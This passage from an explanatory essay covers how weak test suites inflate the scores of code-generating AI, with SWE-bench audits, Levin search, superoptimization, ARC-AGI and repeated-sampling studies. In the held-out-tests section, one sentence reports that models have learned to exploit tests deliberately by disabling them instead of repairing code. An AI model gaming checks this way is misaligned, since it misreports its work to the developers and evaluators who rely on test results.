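Language models propose far better candidates than GenProg did, but weak tests inflate their scores too. EvalPlus, a tool that generates test inputs, extended HumanEval into HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's score with one attempt per problem fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the answers that passed the original tests was wrong. More than a tenth of HumanEval's own reference solutions were also wrong. A reduced set of about 16 tests per problem, chosen to catch faulty programs, lowered GPT-4's score nearly as far, to 78.0%. The bound above is therefore pessimistic for carefully chosen tests, which can catch as many faulty programs as a much larger number of random ones.

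With two test suites for the same problems, one can measure what happens when a model keeps trying until it passes the weaker suite. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* does this by using HumanEval's original tests to select an answer and the extended tests to judge it. The reason for a ceiling is simple. For one task, let a be the probability that an attempt is correct and b the probability that it is wrong but passes. Attempts that fail change nothing, so the model continues until one of these two things happens. The first passing answer is then correct with probability

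a / (a + b)

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression, so extra attempts cannot raise the ceiling.

The paper includes a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model from Meta, in which every HumanEval task is either easy or hard. Each attempt is correct 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% of the time on a hard one, and the original tests accept a quarter of the wrong answers. On a hard task, the chance that an attempt is correct, a, is 0.13, and the chance that it is wrong but passes, b, is 0.87 × 0.25, or about 0.22. The first answer to pass is therefore correct only 37% of the time, compared with 96% on an easy task. Since easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, long runs of attempts occur mostly on hard tasks, where a passing answer is less likely to be correct.

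Weaker models also produced more false positives. Across several model families, a model's ceiling rose almost linearly with its single-attempt accuracy. The weaker models' ceilings were below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling would have let them catch up. The effect came mainly from a subset of tasks with poor tests, as expected, since b is close to zero when the tests are good.

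One false positive was a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list. It picked out the right numbers but rounded them down to whole numbers, so 2.5 became 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed them. Correctness can also depend on requirements other than the output. Another program was logically correct but failed the extended tests because it ran out of time on large inputs.

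Whether false positives matter in practice depends on how much harm they do. The paper scores a correct answer as +1 and a false positive as −4, which might suit software where a hidden bug does more damage than a working function saves in labor. With those scores, and ignoring the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models it compared.

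The same formula applies to a uniform typist, although the study did not include one. Both a and b then depend mostly on program length. If the shortest wrong program that passes is three characters shorter than the shortest correct one, the typist will produce the wrong one about 857,000 (95³) times as often. Random typing is therefore likely to solve the task only if the shortest program that passes is also correct.

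### Passing tests in real repositories

HumanEval's functions are short, while SWE-bench uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives an issue description and the project's code, and must write a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI had software engineers screen for quality.

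Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked the passing patches of three AI tools on this subset. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for the fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' solution, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A patch can behave differently and still be correct, because an issue can have several reasonable solutions. They inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. They estimate that incorrect patches counted as passing raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

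That correction is modest compared with the one to GenProg's results. Most patches that passed probably behaved correctly, though the true error rate could be higher because "certainly incorrect" is a strict standard.

Passing tests is even weaker evidence that a project would accept the code. In 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic tests with human review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave the issues to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could not see the tests. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). Reviewers examined 15 of its solutions and found that none could be merged as it stood.

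Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the comparison rests on very few cases. If half of all passing solutions were good enough to merge, all four would still be unmergeable about 6% of the time. Only one of the four had a fault in its core functionality, so most were not false positives in the sense of computing the wrong thing. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing solution mergeable, while the original human work on an average issue took 1.3 hours.

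In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for that, METR found that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged. The AI systems' success rate was about 24 percentage points higher when judged by the tests than when judged by the maintainers. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to breaking other code and failing to fix the issue.

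These systems date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. METR also notes that the AI systems had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor normally would. The comparison is still useful because it separates two limits of test suites. A test suite can miss wrong behavior, producing false positives, and it does not assess documentation or readability. Adding more tests of behavior would not change the second limit.

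### Correct answers that the tests reject

Test suites also make the opposite error, which is a direct counterexample to step 2. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of cases. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that were not in the description, and in 18.8% they checked for features that were missing from it.

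One task is to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' solution happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A patch that solves the problem another way, or names the function differently, fails before the tests check any behavior.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. If the remaining 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. METR's maintainers reviewed AI patches that the tests had rejected and found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. The sample is small, and many of the patches came from weaker models that had presumably just got the answer wrong.

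False rejections make little difference to the monkey argument when attempts are unlimited, because some correct program will use the required name and a random typist will eventually produce it. The search will take longer, though, because the 14 characters of `get_annotation` add about 92 bits that have nothing to do with solving the problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* likewise treats false rejections as the less serious error when a model can keep sampling, although a task whose tests reject every correct answer is conceivable.

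False rejections matter more when someone uses the results to judge a generator, because they lower the scores of capable systems and can reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. On a task like that, a pass is better evidence that the model has seen the answer than that it can work one out. All the models OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

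OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five engineers reviewing the same tasks judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict and rejected working solutions, while others had poor coverage and accepted incomplete ones. The engineers named poor coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

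The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Broken tests alone could hardly have produced such a large rise, since the tests didn't change. But they make the last 20 or 30 points hard to interpret, because a model that fails there may have written a correct program. A model may also pass by reproducing a memorised answer.

### Narrowing the gap

These faults belong largely to particular test suites, and better checking is available. Three methods help, and each fixes a different weakness.

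Held-out tests can catch programs that merely fit the tests they were built from. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues objected that researchers were judging repair systems by the same tests the systems had used to construct their patches, which cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that merely fits. In *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025), Ahmed and Shinnar asked the same question about language models, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, one AI tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying model, 229 patches passed this visible test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the developers' hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of the 176 patches that passed the visible test (33.0%) failed the hidden ones.

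Ahmed and Shinnar also let the model revise its work when a patch failed the visible test. This produced 22 more passes with each model, but the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. In one case, the issue was a mix-up between single and double quotation marks, and the revised program chained three text replacements just to satisfy the test. Models have also learned to exploit tests more deliberately, for instance by disabling them instead of repairing the code.

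The bound shows why held-out tests are effective. Suppose a search tries a million wrong programs, each with a 5% failure rate, against 100 visible tests, and about 5,900 pass. If the searcher picks one of these and submits it to 100 new random tests, it has only a 0.6% chance of passing them all. N is now 1, so the size of the earlier search no longer matters. But if the searcher runs all 5,900 against the new tests and keeps any that pass, about 35 wrong programs will remain, because the new tests have become part of the search.

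Generating random test inputs is an easy way to raise m, but every new input needs a correct output to compare with. HumanEval's unscrambling problem comes with the scrambling function, so a tester can scramble any number of random strings, run the candidate on each result and check whether the original comes back. Most tasks have no such shortcut, and the tester needs either a trusted reference program or a weaker check. Yang (2017) describes Opad, which generates new tests for repaired programs and looks only for crashes and memory errors. Even this removed 321 of 427 bad patches (75.2%) from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR, though the remaining quarter caused no crash or memory error that it detected.

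A stronger check is a property, a statement that must hold for every input, such as "sorting a list leaves its length unchanged". The computer tests it on random examples. Gissurarson and Applis (2022) built a repair tool for Haskell around such properties, and observe that a well-written property often covers as much as hundreds of ordinary tests. Testers can also target likely mistakes instead of testing random inputs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens SWE-bench by writing wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writing new tests that reject them. It also tries to avoid tests that depend on the details of the developers' solution, because a stricter suite can easily reject correct programs.

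A proof checker removes the uncertainty about untested inputs by verifying a formal proof that the program meets a stated requirement on every input. The error rate e can then be arbitrarily small, and the check cannot miss the equilateral triangles. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* treats proof checkers as oracles without false positives, so they don't limit what repeated attempts can achieve.

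A proof checker still can't determine whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list, and states the requirement as "each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it". The function body `return[]` meets this requirement, and the proof is trivial, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. It is eight characters long, while `return sorted(l)` is 16, so a blind search would reach the useless program first. The author can fix the statement by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input, but somebody has to notice that this condition is missing. Proof checking replaces doubt about a program's behavior on untested inputs with doubt about a statement, which is usually much shorter and which people can read.

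## Program search that uses no language model

Mathematical proof was one of the first areas where AI researchers considered a monkey-typing baseline. In the 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theory Machine, an early AI program that proved theorems of elementary logic from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) they compared it with a method that needs no ingenuity. This method starts from the axioms, applies every permitted rule in every possible way, does the same to the results, and stops when it produces the wanted theorem. They called it the British Museum algorithm, after its "supposed originators". The name presumably refers to the physicist Arthur Eddington's monkeys of 1928, an army of which, as Plus recounts, "might write all the books in the British Museum".

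The algorithm has a big advantage over a typist because everything it produces is a valid proof of something, but it is still too slow. Newell, Shaw and Simon worked out that its first thousand or so theorems would include only six of the sixty-odd in the chapter they were using, and that generating the rest might take hundreds of thousands of years.

Their own program worked backward from the goal, the theorem to be proved. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the goal by replacing variables with other expressions. If it found none, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies the goal" and tried to prove A instead. It used a similarity test to skip known theorems whose structure was too unlike the goal's. With these heuristics (rules of thumb that usually help), the program proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems, about half of them in under a minute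 each. Exhaustive search would eventually prove the other 14, but a heuristic search is not guaranteed to find a proof even when one exists.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a search method that keeps the guarantee and is, in one sense, as fast as any method can be. It applies to any problem whose answers a program can check quickly. A simple version runs in phases, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

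1. In phase i, run every program of at most i bits, giving a program of l bits a limit of 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps.
2. Pass each program's output to the checker, and stop if the checker accepts it.
3. Otherwise go on to phase i + 1, which doubles every program's limit and adds the programs that are one bit longer.

Shorter programs get more time, and no program can hold up the others by running forever. On a coding task, the search can also submit the programs themselves to the test suite, but the time limit then has to cover running the tests.

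The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that each program marks its own end, as in the coding theorem. The fractions 2⁻ˡ then add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps. A program of l bits that produces an accepted answer in t steps, checking included, will finish in the first phase where 2ⁱ⁻ˡ is at least t. In that phase 2ⁱ is less than 2 × 2ˡ × t. Each phase has twice the budget of the one before, so all of them together take less than twice the last one's budget, and

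total steps < 4 × 2ˡ × t

For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the search ends by phase 30, after at most about 2.1 billion steps.

This bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including the fastest one, which nobody needs to know in advance. The factor 4 × 2ˡ depends on that program's length but not on the size of the problem, so even as problems grow, the search takes at most a fixed multiple of the fastest program's time.

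The difficulty is the fixed factor, which doubles with every extra bit of program length. Schaul and Schmidhuber point out in *Towards Practical Universal Search* that the fastest program for many problems is unlikely to fit in 50 bits, which is less than eight characters on a 95-key keyboard. Even 50 bits mean a slowdown of about 10¹⁵, so the search would take some 36,000 years to find a program that runs in a thousandth of a second. Marcus Hutter found a variant that replaces the multiplying factor with an added amount of time, but that amount can also be enormous.

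Levin doubts that the constants have to be so large. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, a paper based on a 2021 talk, he observes that human brains "evolved on jumping in trees, not on writing math articles", and yet people prove hard theorems. He suspects that people have a built-in guessing method that is fairly universal and fairly efficient, with an internal language that wastes few bits, though he calls this just a feeling. He asks whether there is a search algorithm that no other can beat by a factor of ten on infinitely many cases.

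Human success seems weak evidence here, because mathematicians start with centuries of definitions and lemmas that, like a well-designed keyboard, make a long argument short to write down. Levin grants that such proofs are the collective work of many minds, but adds that computers can easily search all the mathematics papers ever written, so access to the literature can't be the whole explanation. Earlier theorems in the *Principia* chapter also shortened proofs for the Logic Theory Machine, which could use them as steps in later ones. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver applies the idea to universal search by letting new programs reuse those that solved earlier problems, and it learned a general solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in a fairly short time.

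### Making the space smaller

Schaul and Schmidhuber keep Levin's algorithm but change the programming language, giving short codes to a few powerful instructions suited to the problem. They describe an unavoidable trade-off in which reducing the slowdown makes the language more biased and less general. In the extreme case, the language contains only one program, which someone already knows will work, so the designer has solved the problem and left nothing to search for.

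In their own experiment, the task was to decide whether formulas with 250 true-or-false variables could be satisfied. The search only had to divide time between two solvers that other researchers had written, one of which could be run with many different random seeds. It was never more than three times slower than the better solver. That is useful in practice, because one solver was fast on satisfiable formulas but never stopped on unsatisfiable ones.

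cybertronai, which publishes an animated reconstruction of Levin search, gives an example where the search does more. The input is a string of 100 bits, and the task is to add up the positions of the ones. The search gets three examples and a small language for generating the weight of each position. It finds the right three-instruction program on its 58th try. Fitting 100 weights directly to the same three examples fails, because a great many sets of weights match them and most give wrong sums on new strings. The search tries so few programs that three examples are enough to rule out the wrong ones.

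Besides choosing a good language, practical systems can use enumerative synthesis, which builds a program from examples by trying candidates in order of size. For the earlier even-number function, the examples might be the inputs 2, 4 and 7, and the language might have four values (n, 0, 1 and 2) and four operations (+, −, % and ==). The solution `n%2==0` is five tokens long.

| Which five-token candidates the search considers | Number |
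|---|---|
| Every sequence of the eight tokens | 32,768 |
| Well-formed expressions only | 2,048 |
| Expressions of the right type | 384 |
| Expressions built from parts that behave differently on the examples | 112 |

The second row leaves out nonsense such as `n n % ==` and counts different bracketings separately. The third row counts only programs whose types are correct. The function must return true or false, so its last operation must be ==, and it must compare two numbers.

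The last reduction comes from running each part of a program on the test inputs and discarding parts that duplicate earlier outputs. There are 48 ways to combine two of the four values by +, − or %. On the inputs 2, 4 and 7, n+0 gives the same outputs as n, so the search discards it and builds nothing from it. Other combinations divide by zero. Only 14 of the 48 give a new set of outputs, and comparing each of those with each of the four values, in either order, makes 112 candidates. Two pass, `n%2==0` and its mirror image `0==n%2`. With a full keyboard, the typist could also pass the same three tests with `return n<7`, but this search can't produce that program because its language has neither < nor 7.

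If any program fits the examples, at least one still will after parts are discarded this way, because each discarded part can be replaced by one that gave the same outputs. But the search can lose the correct program. The expression 1%n equals 1 on all three inputs, so the search treats it as the number 1, but it equals 0 when n = 1. If 1 is added to the example inputs, the search has to regroup its parts. The savings also shrink as programs grow, because longer programs have many more distinct behaviors and the search has to keep each one on its list.

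Within those limits, the approach works well enough for ordinary office software. Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, takes one or two examples of how a user wants to change a column of text, such as turning full names into initials. It then searches a small language of text operations for a program that makes that change.

### When the shortest program is the goal

Exhaustive search is most useful when the goal is to find the shortest possible program. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a system that takes a short piece of machine code and looks for the shortest sequence of instructions that computes the same function. It tries all sequences of one instruction, then all sequences of two, and so on.

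Massalin's program found a way to compute the sign of a number (−1 for negative numbers, 0 for zero and 1 for positive numbers) with four arithmetic instructions for the Motorola 68000 processor. A programmer would normally use comparisons and jumps, but this version has no jumps. The first instruction doubles the number, which pushes its sign bit into a one-bit flag used for carrying, and the other three turn that flag into the answer.

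With two registers (the processor's storage slots) and ten instructions that each take two registers, there are 40 possible lines and 40⁴, or 2.56 million, four-line programs. Testing them all takes less than a minute at only 50,000 tests a second. Testing every twelve-line program would take more than 500 years, even at a billion tests a second.

Massalin's key idea was to test candidates quickly. Proving that two pieces of machine code are equivalent is slow, so the system first ran each candidate on a few inputs and compared its outputs with those of the original code. Nearly all candidates failed immediately. Those that passed still need a proof or a careful reading, because they may be wrong on other inputs. But if every shorter sequence fails some test, a correct survivor is the shortest program possible with the instructions allowed. A method that skips candidates can't show this unless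 it rules them out some other way.

### Partial scores

All these searches get only a pass or fail for each candidate. An oracle that returns a score can make a search far shorter. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins imagined a monkey trying to type "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" on a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar. The phrase has 28 characters, so there are 27²⁸ (about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰) possible strings. At a billion strings a second, random typing would take around 4 × 10²³ years on average to produce the phrase.

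If the oracle confirms each letter separately, the monkey tries up to 27 keys for the first position, keeps the correct one, and moves on to the second. If it never repeats a wrong key, it needs at most 28 × 27 = 756 guesses, and about 392 on average.

Dawkins's own program used slightly less information than a search that is told which letters are correct. It copied a random string many times with occasional errors, kept the copy that most resembled the target, and repeated the process. One run reached the target after 43 generations. The number of matching letters is nearly as useful as letter-by-letter confirmation, since a search can change one letter at a time and check whether the number rises.

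He warned that the example misleads in one respect, because evolution has no distant target. It also misleads about program search, because the oracle must already contain the phrase to count matching letters, and somebody who already has the correct program doesn't need to search for it. (Massalin is an exception, having started with a correct program and searched for a shorter one.) A test suite contains only the right outputs, and the share of tests passed is a much poorer guide to the program's text than a count of matching letters.

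For the even-number function, `return True` passes about half of any balanced set of tests, while `return n%2==1` fails all of them despite being one character away from a correct program. A search that follows the score would keep the first and discard the second, although no small change to `return True` improves it. Most random strings fail every test, so the scores give the search no direction at the start. A suite of seven or eight tests, the average in HumanEval, also allows very few different scores. The program-repair searches that did no better than random choice often had only one failing test, so their score was effectively pass or fail.

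Scores help when parts of a program contribute separately to the output. If a function has to return a name, a date and a total, a program that gets the date right probably contains code worth keeping. A score's usefulness therefore depends on the task as well as the number of tests.

### Grid puzzles

The best-known recent contest for program search is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows two to six pairs of colored grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but all the rules use ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement, and whether two things are the same.

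Johan Sokrates Wind, competing as "icecuber", won the first public contest in 2020 with a brute-force program that chained together hand-written grid operations and kept the chains that reproduced the examples. It solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, and all the entries combined solved about half. By 2024 the leaders were neural systems that adapted to each puzzle while working on it, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the winning score on the original benchmark as 53.5%. The second version left out the puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combines two or more rules in each puzzle. This must mean puzzles that brute force could solve with the languages and computing time of those earlier searches, because enumeration with no limit on either would solve every puzzle.

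*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, which returns to program search with no neural network. AlexNot evolves a population of programs and prefers those that best compress the examples, meaning that they are short and leave few errors to correct. It solves 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, in about 30 seconds of processor time each. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 a puzzle.

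AlexNot can use a partial score because a program can compare its output with an example grid cell by cell. This score can mislead, as test scores do, because a program that copies its input gets nearly all the cells right when a rule changes only a few.

Its other advantage is a set of built-in pattern-matchers, based on the ideas that the puzzles use, which guide the search toward likely programs. Even at a million candidates a second, a 30-second search could try only about 30 million programs (about 25 bits), too few to cover every six-token program in a 20-token language. A rule such as "move the largest shape until it touches the wall, then recolor it" would take far more than six tokens if the language described grids one cell at a time. It could fit within that limit if "largest shape" and "move until it touches" were single tokens and something in the grids guided the search to them.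 The pattern-matchers, which encode what people know about grids like these, probably provide much of this help.

That needn't count as cheating, since the benchmark's designers announced which ideas the puzzles would use, and people also bring those ideas to the puzzles. But anyone building a system can look at the public puzzles while deciding which patterns to include, so the score is hard to compare with results on hidden puzzles. Case and Danger describe 13.33% as on a par with the top three private scores of 2025, but it is close only to the third. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the contest, lists those scores as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%.

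| Solver | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 at medium effort, April 2025 | about 3% | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| AlexNot, 2026 | 13.33% | public evaluation set |
| NVARC, neural winner of 2025 | 24.03% | private evaluation set |
| AlexNot and NVARC combined, 2026 | 31.53% | Kaggle leaderboard |
| Average person | 60% | human testing |
| Frieder's coding agents, December 2026 | 87.22% | Kaggle public leaderboard |

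A search with no neural network would have been well ahead of o3 in the spring of 2025. Even the people in the human tests averaged only 60% at that time, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The search is now far behind the system in the last row, which Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. That system runs an open language model on four graphics processors for up to twelve hours, or up to 12 processor-minutes for each of the contest's 240 hidden puzzles, so AlexNot still uses much less computing time.

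The combined score suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses, but differences between the two hidden sets may make the seven-point gain inexact. For ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid pairs with small interactive games, Case and Danger offer only design sketches. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model.

Frieder's agents also write programs, run them on the examples and revise the ones that fail. Their search uses the same kind of checker as AlexNot, so the checker can't explain the gap between 13% and 87%. Some of the gap may come from the larger budget and the different puzzles, but most of it probably comes from better candidate programs.

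### What a search can afford

Enumeration works under conditions that fit into one inequality. If the language has K tokens, the shortest passing program has L of them, and one test takes c seconds, then trying everything up to that length takes roughly Kᴸ × c seconds. With B seconds of computing time available, the search is sure to succeed if

L × log₂ K + log₂ c ≤ log₂ B

So the solution must be short, the language small and the test quick, and one of these can make up for another only up to a point. L matters most, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible programs by K. Reducing K usually increases L, since a language with fewer tokens needs more of them to express the same program. Massalin's four-line program and the 58-try search satisfy the inequality easily. The British Museum algorithm fails it because the proofs are too long, even though they can be checked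 quickly.

Writing code for real software takes far more attempts than such a search can make. Suppose that a project's test suite takes a minute to run and that a company gives the search a thousand machines for a day. The search can then make 1.44 million attempts, or about 20 bits' worth, which is enough to try every string of three characters on a full keyboard or four tokens from a vocabulary of 20. A real project has thousands of names that a patch might need to mention, and with 5,000 of them in the vocabulary, the search couldn't try every pair of tokens. It could try every single-line deletion, because a 10,000-line program has only 10,000 of them, about 13 bits' worth, and the thousand machines could test them all in ten minutes.

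## Repeated sampling from a trained model

A blind search gets almost nowhere in a real project with about a million attempts (20 bits), but a language model can make substantial progress with about 250 (8 bits). In 2024 Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model for writing code, 250 attempts at each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a version of SWE-bench in which a fix has to change only one file. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

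People often cite the *Large Language Monkeys* experiment when they compare AI to random typing. Its attempts were random only in that the model drew each token from its own probabilities. Each attempt was an independent session in which the model read the issue, used software tools to look through the project, and edited a file.

### Stronger and weaker monkeys

Brown and colleagues also tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on four other sets of tasks, with 10,000 samples per problem. Two sets were math word problems (the grade-school GSM8K and the harder MATH), one was formal mathematics in Lean, and one was competitive programming problems from CodeContests. Coverage rose on all four as samples increased. On MATH, the smaller model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000.

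The MATH figure comes from checking every sample against the known answer, which someone with a new problem wouldn't have. When the researchers instead chose an answer by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers, the largest gain over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because these methods couldn't reliably pick out the correct samples.

Some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led the smaller Llama to the right answer on GSM8K. They judged over 90% of them sound. Even on problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 chains were sound, and three of the other four came from a problem whose official answer was wrong. These results suggest that few of the correct answers on GSM8K were lucky guesses. They are weaker evidence about a model like Pythia-160M, which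 has only 160 million parameters and went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH with repeated sampling, because guessing common answers may have helped it a lot there.

The CodeContests results are the most informative for the monkey argument. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. All eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw less code in training. Ten thousand attempts and a checker were not enough for the Pythia models, even though they had learned from a great deal of text and were far better informed than a monkey typing at random.

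Repeated sampling can also save money. With the same software tools, five attempts per issue from DeepSeek solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80. One attempt per issue from GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39, and one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. The comparison slightly favors DeepSeek, because its successes were identified using the benchmark's tests, which someone with an open issue usually doesn't have yet.

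Sampling a weaker model many times is not always the more efficient choice. For a fixed amount of computation, the smaller Llama had higher coverage than the larger one on both sets of word problems and on the Lean problems, but the larger one almost always did better on CodeContests. The dollar figures are based on 2024 models and prices, so they are out of date.

### Where the power law comes from

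Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a simple curve,

coverage ≈ exp(−a × k⁻ᵇ)

where k is the number of attempts, and a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the tasks. For the smaller Llama on CodeContests, a is 3.88 and b is 0.11, so the curve rises from about 2% with one attempt to about 24% with 10,000. If the same curve held further out, solving half of the problems would take several million attempts each.

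The slow rise seems odd because, on a single task, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls exponentially. If p is 0.1, ten attempts all fail 35% of the time, and a hundred all fail less than once in 30,000 times. The curve above contains a power of k, which shrinks much more slowly.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia models' repeated attempts at 128 MATH problems. They found that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across problems fell more slowly because p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varied enormously between problems. After k attempts, most of the problems still unsolved are those with p below roughly 1/k. Making ten times as many attempts will solve most of the problems with p just below 1/k, but few of the much harder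 ones.

Suppose a benchmark's tasks have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing k times is then 1/(k + 1), so 10% of the benchmark remains unsolved after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every task instead had a success rate of 0.5, the single-attempt score would be the same, but only 0.2% of the benchmark would remain unsolved after 9 attempts.

Suppose that for small p, the share of tasks with a success rate below p is proportional to pᵇ. Substituting 1/k for p suggests that the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is proportional to k⁻ᵇ, which Schaeffer and colleagues prove for large k. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a benchmark whose unsolved share follows a power law must have such a tail of very hard tasks. When coverage is close to 1, the unsolved share is nearly equal to the negative logarithm of coverage, the quantity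 that Brown and colleagues' curve describes.

The steady rise reflects how difficulty varies across the benchmark, and it doesn't predict how many samples any particular task will need. A task that the model has a one in 100,000 chance of solving per sample will usually show no successes in 10,000 samples, just like a task it can never solve. Schaeffer and colleagues get around this partly by using the number of tasks with no successes to estimate the shape of the difficulty distribution's tail. On synthetic data, their method needed roughly a hundred to ten thousand times less computation than fitting the curve directly.

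### Choosing what to submit

Large sampling budgets predate 2024. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) described a DeepMind system that wrote up to a million programs for each competitive programming problem. Contests penalize wrong submissions, so AlphaCode submitted at most ten. It first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of the programs. Because thousands could still remain, a second model wrote extra inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, because wrong programs are less likely than correct ones to give matching outputs.

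AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the validation problems when it chose ten submissions per problem from 1,000 samples, 31.8% when it chose from 100,000 and 34.2% when it chose from a million. In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, its average ranking was in the top 54.3%, which improved to the top 48.8% without the ten-submission limit.

Li and colleagues also ran two comparisons relevant to the monkey-typing baseline. The first tested how much a model with a billion parameters gained from training on a large body of public code before it trained on competition problems. The model solved 12.4% of the problems from 1,000 samples with that first stage, and 10.5% from 100,000 samples without it. Training on public code therefore helped more than a hundredfold increase in attempts, or over 6.6 bits of search, even though both models had trained on thousands of competition problems.

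The other comparison, copying complete solutions from the training set, is close to guessing from a list. It solved none of the validation problems. Based on the dataset's averages, the training set holds more than four million correct solutions to other problems, so trying them all would be about 22 bits of search. The small model solved an eighth of the validation problems with a thousand samples, or about 10 bits.

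Two years later, OpenAI found that the number of submissions had an even larger effect. It entered o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 trained further on code, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 600 points in total. A gold medal required about 360 points. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several ways of choosing submissions.

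| System | Submissions per problem | How the system chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | by clustering and scoring | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | no selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | most computation, from 1,024 samples | 395.64 |

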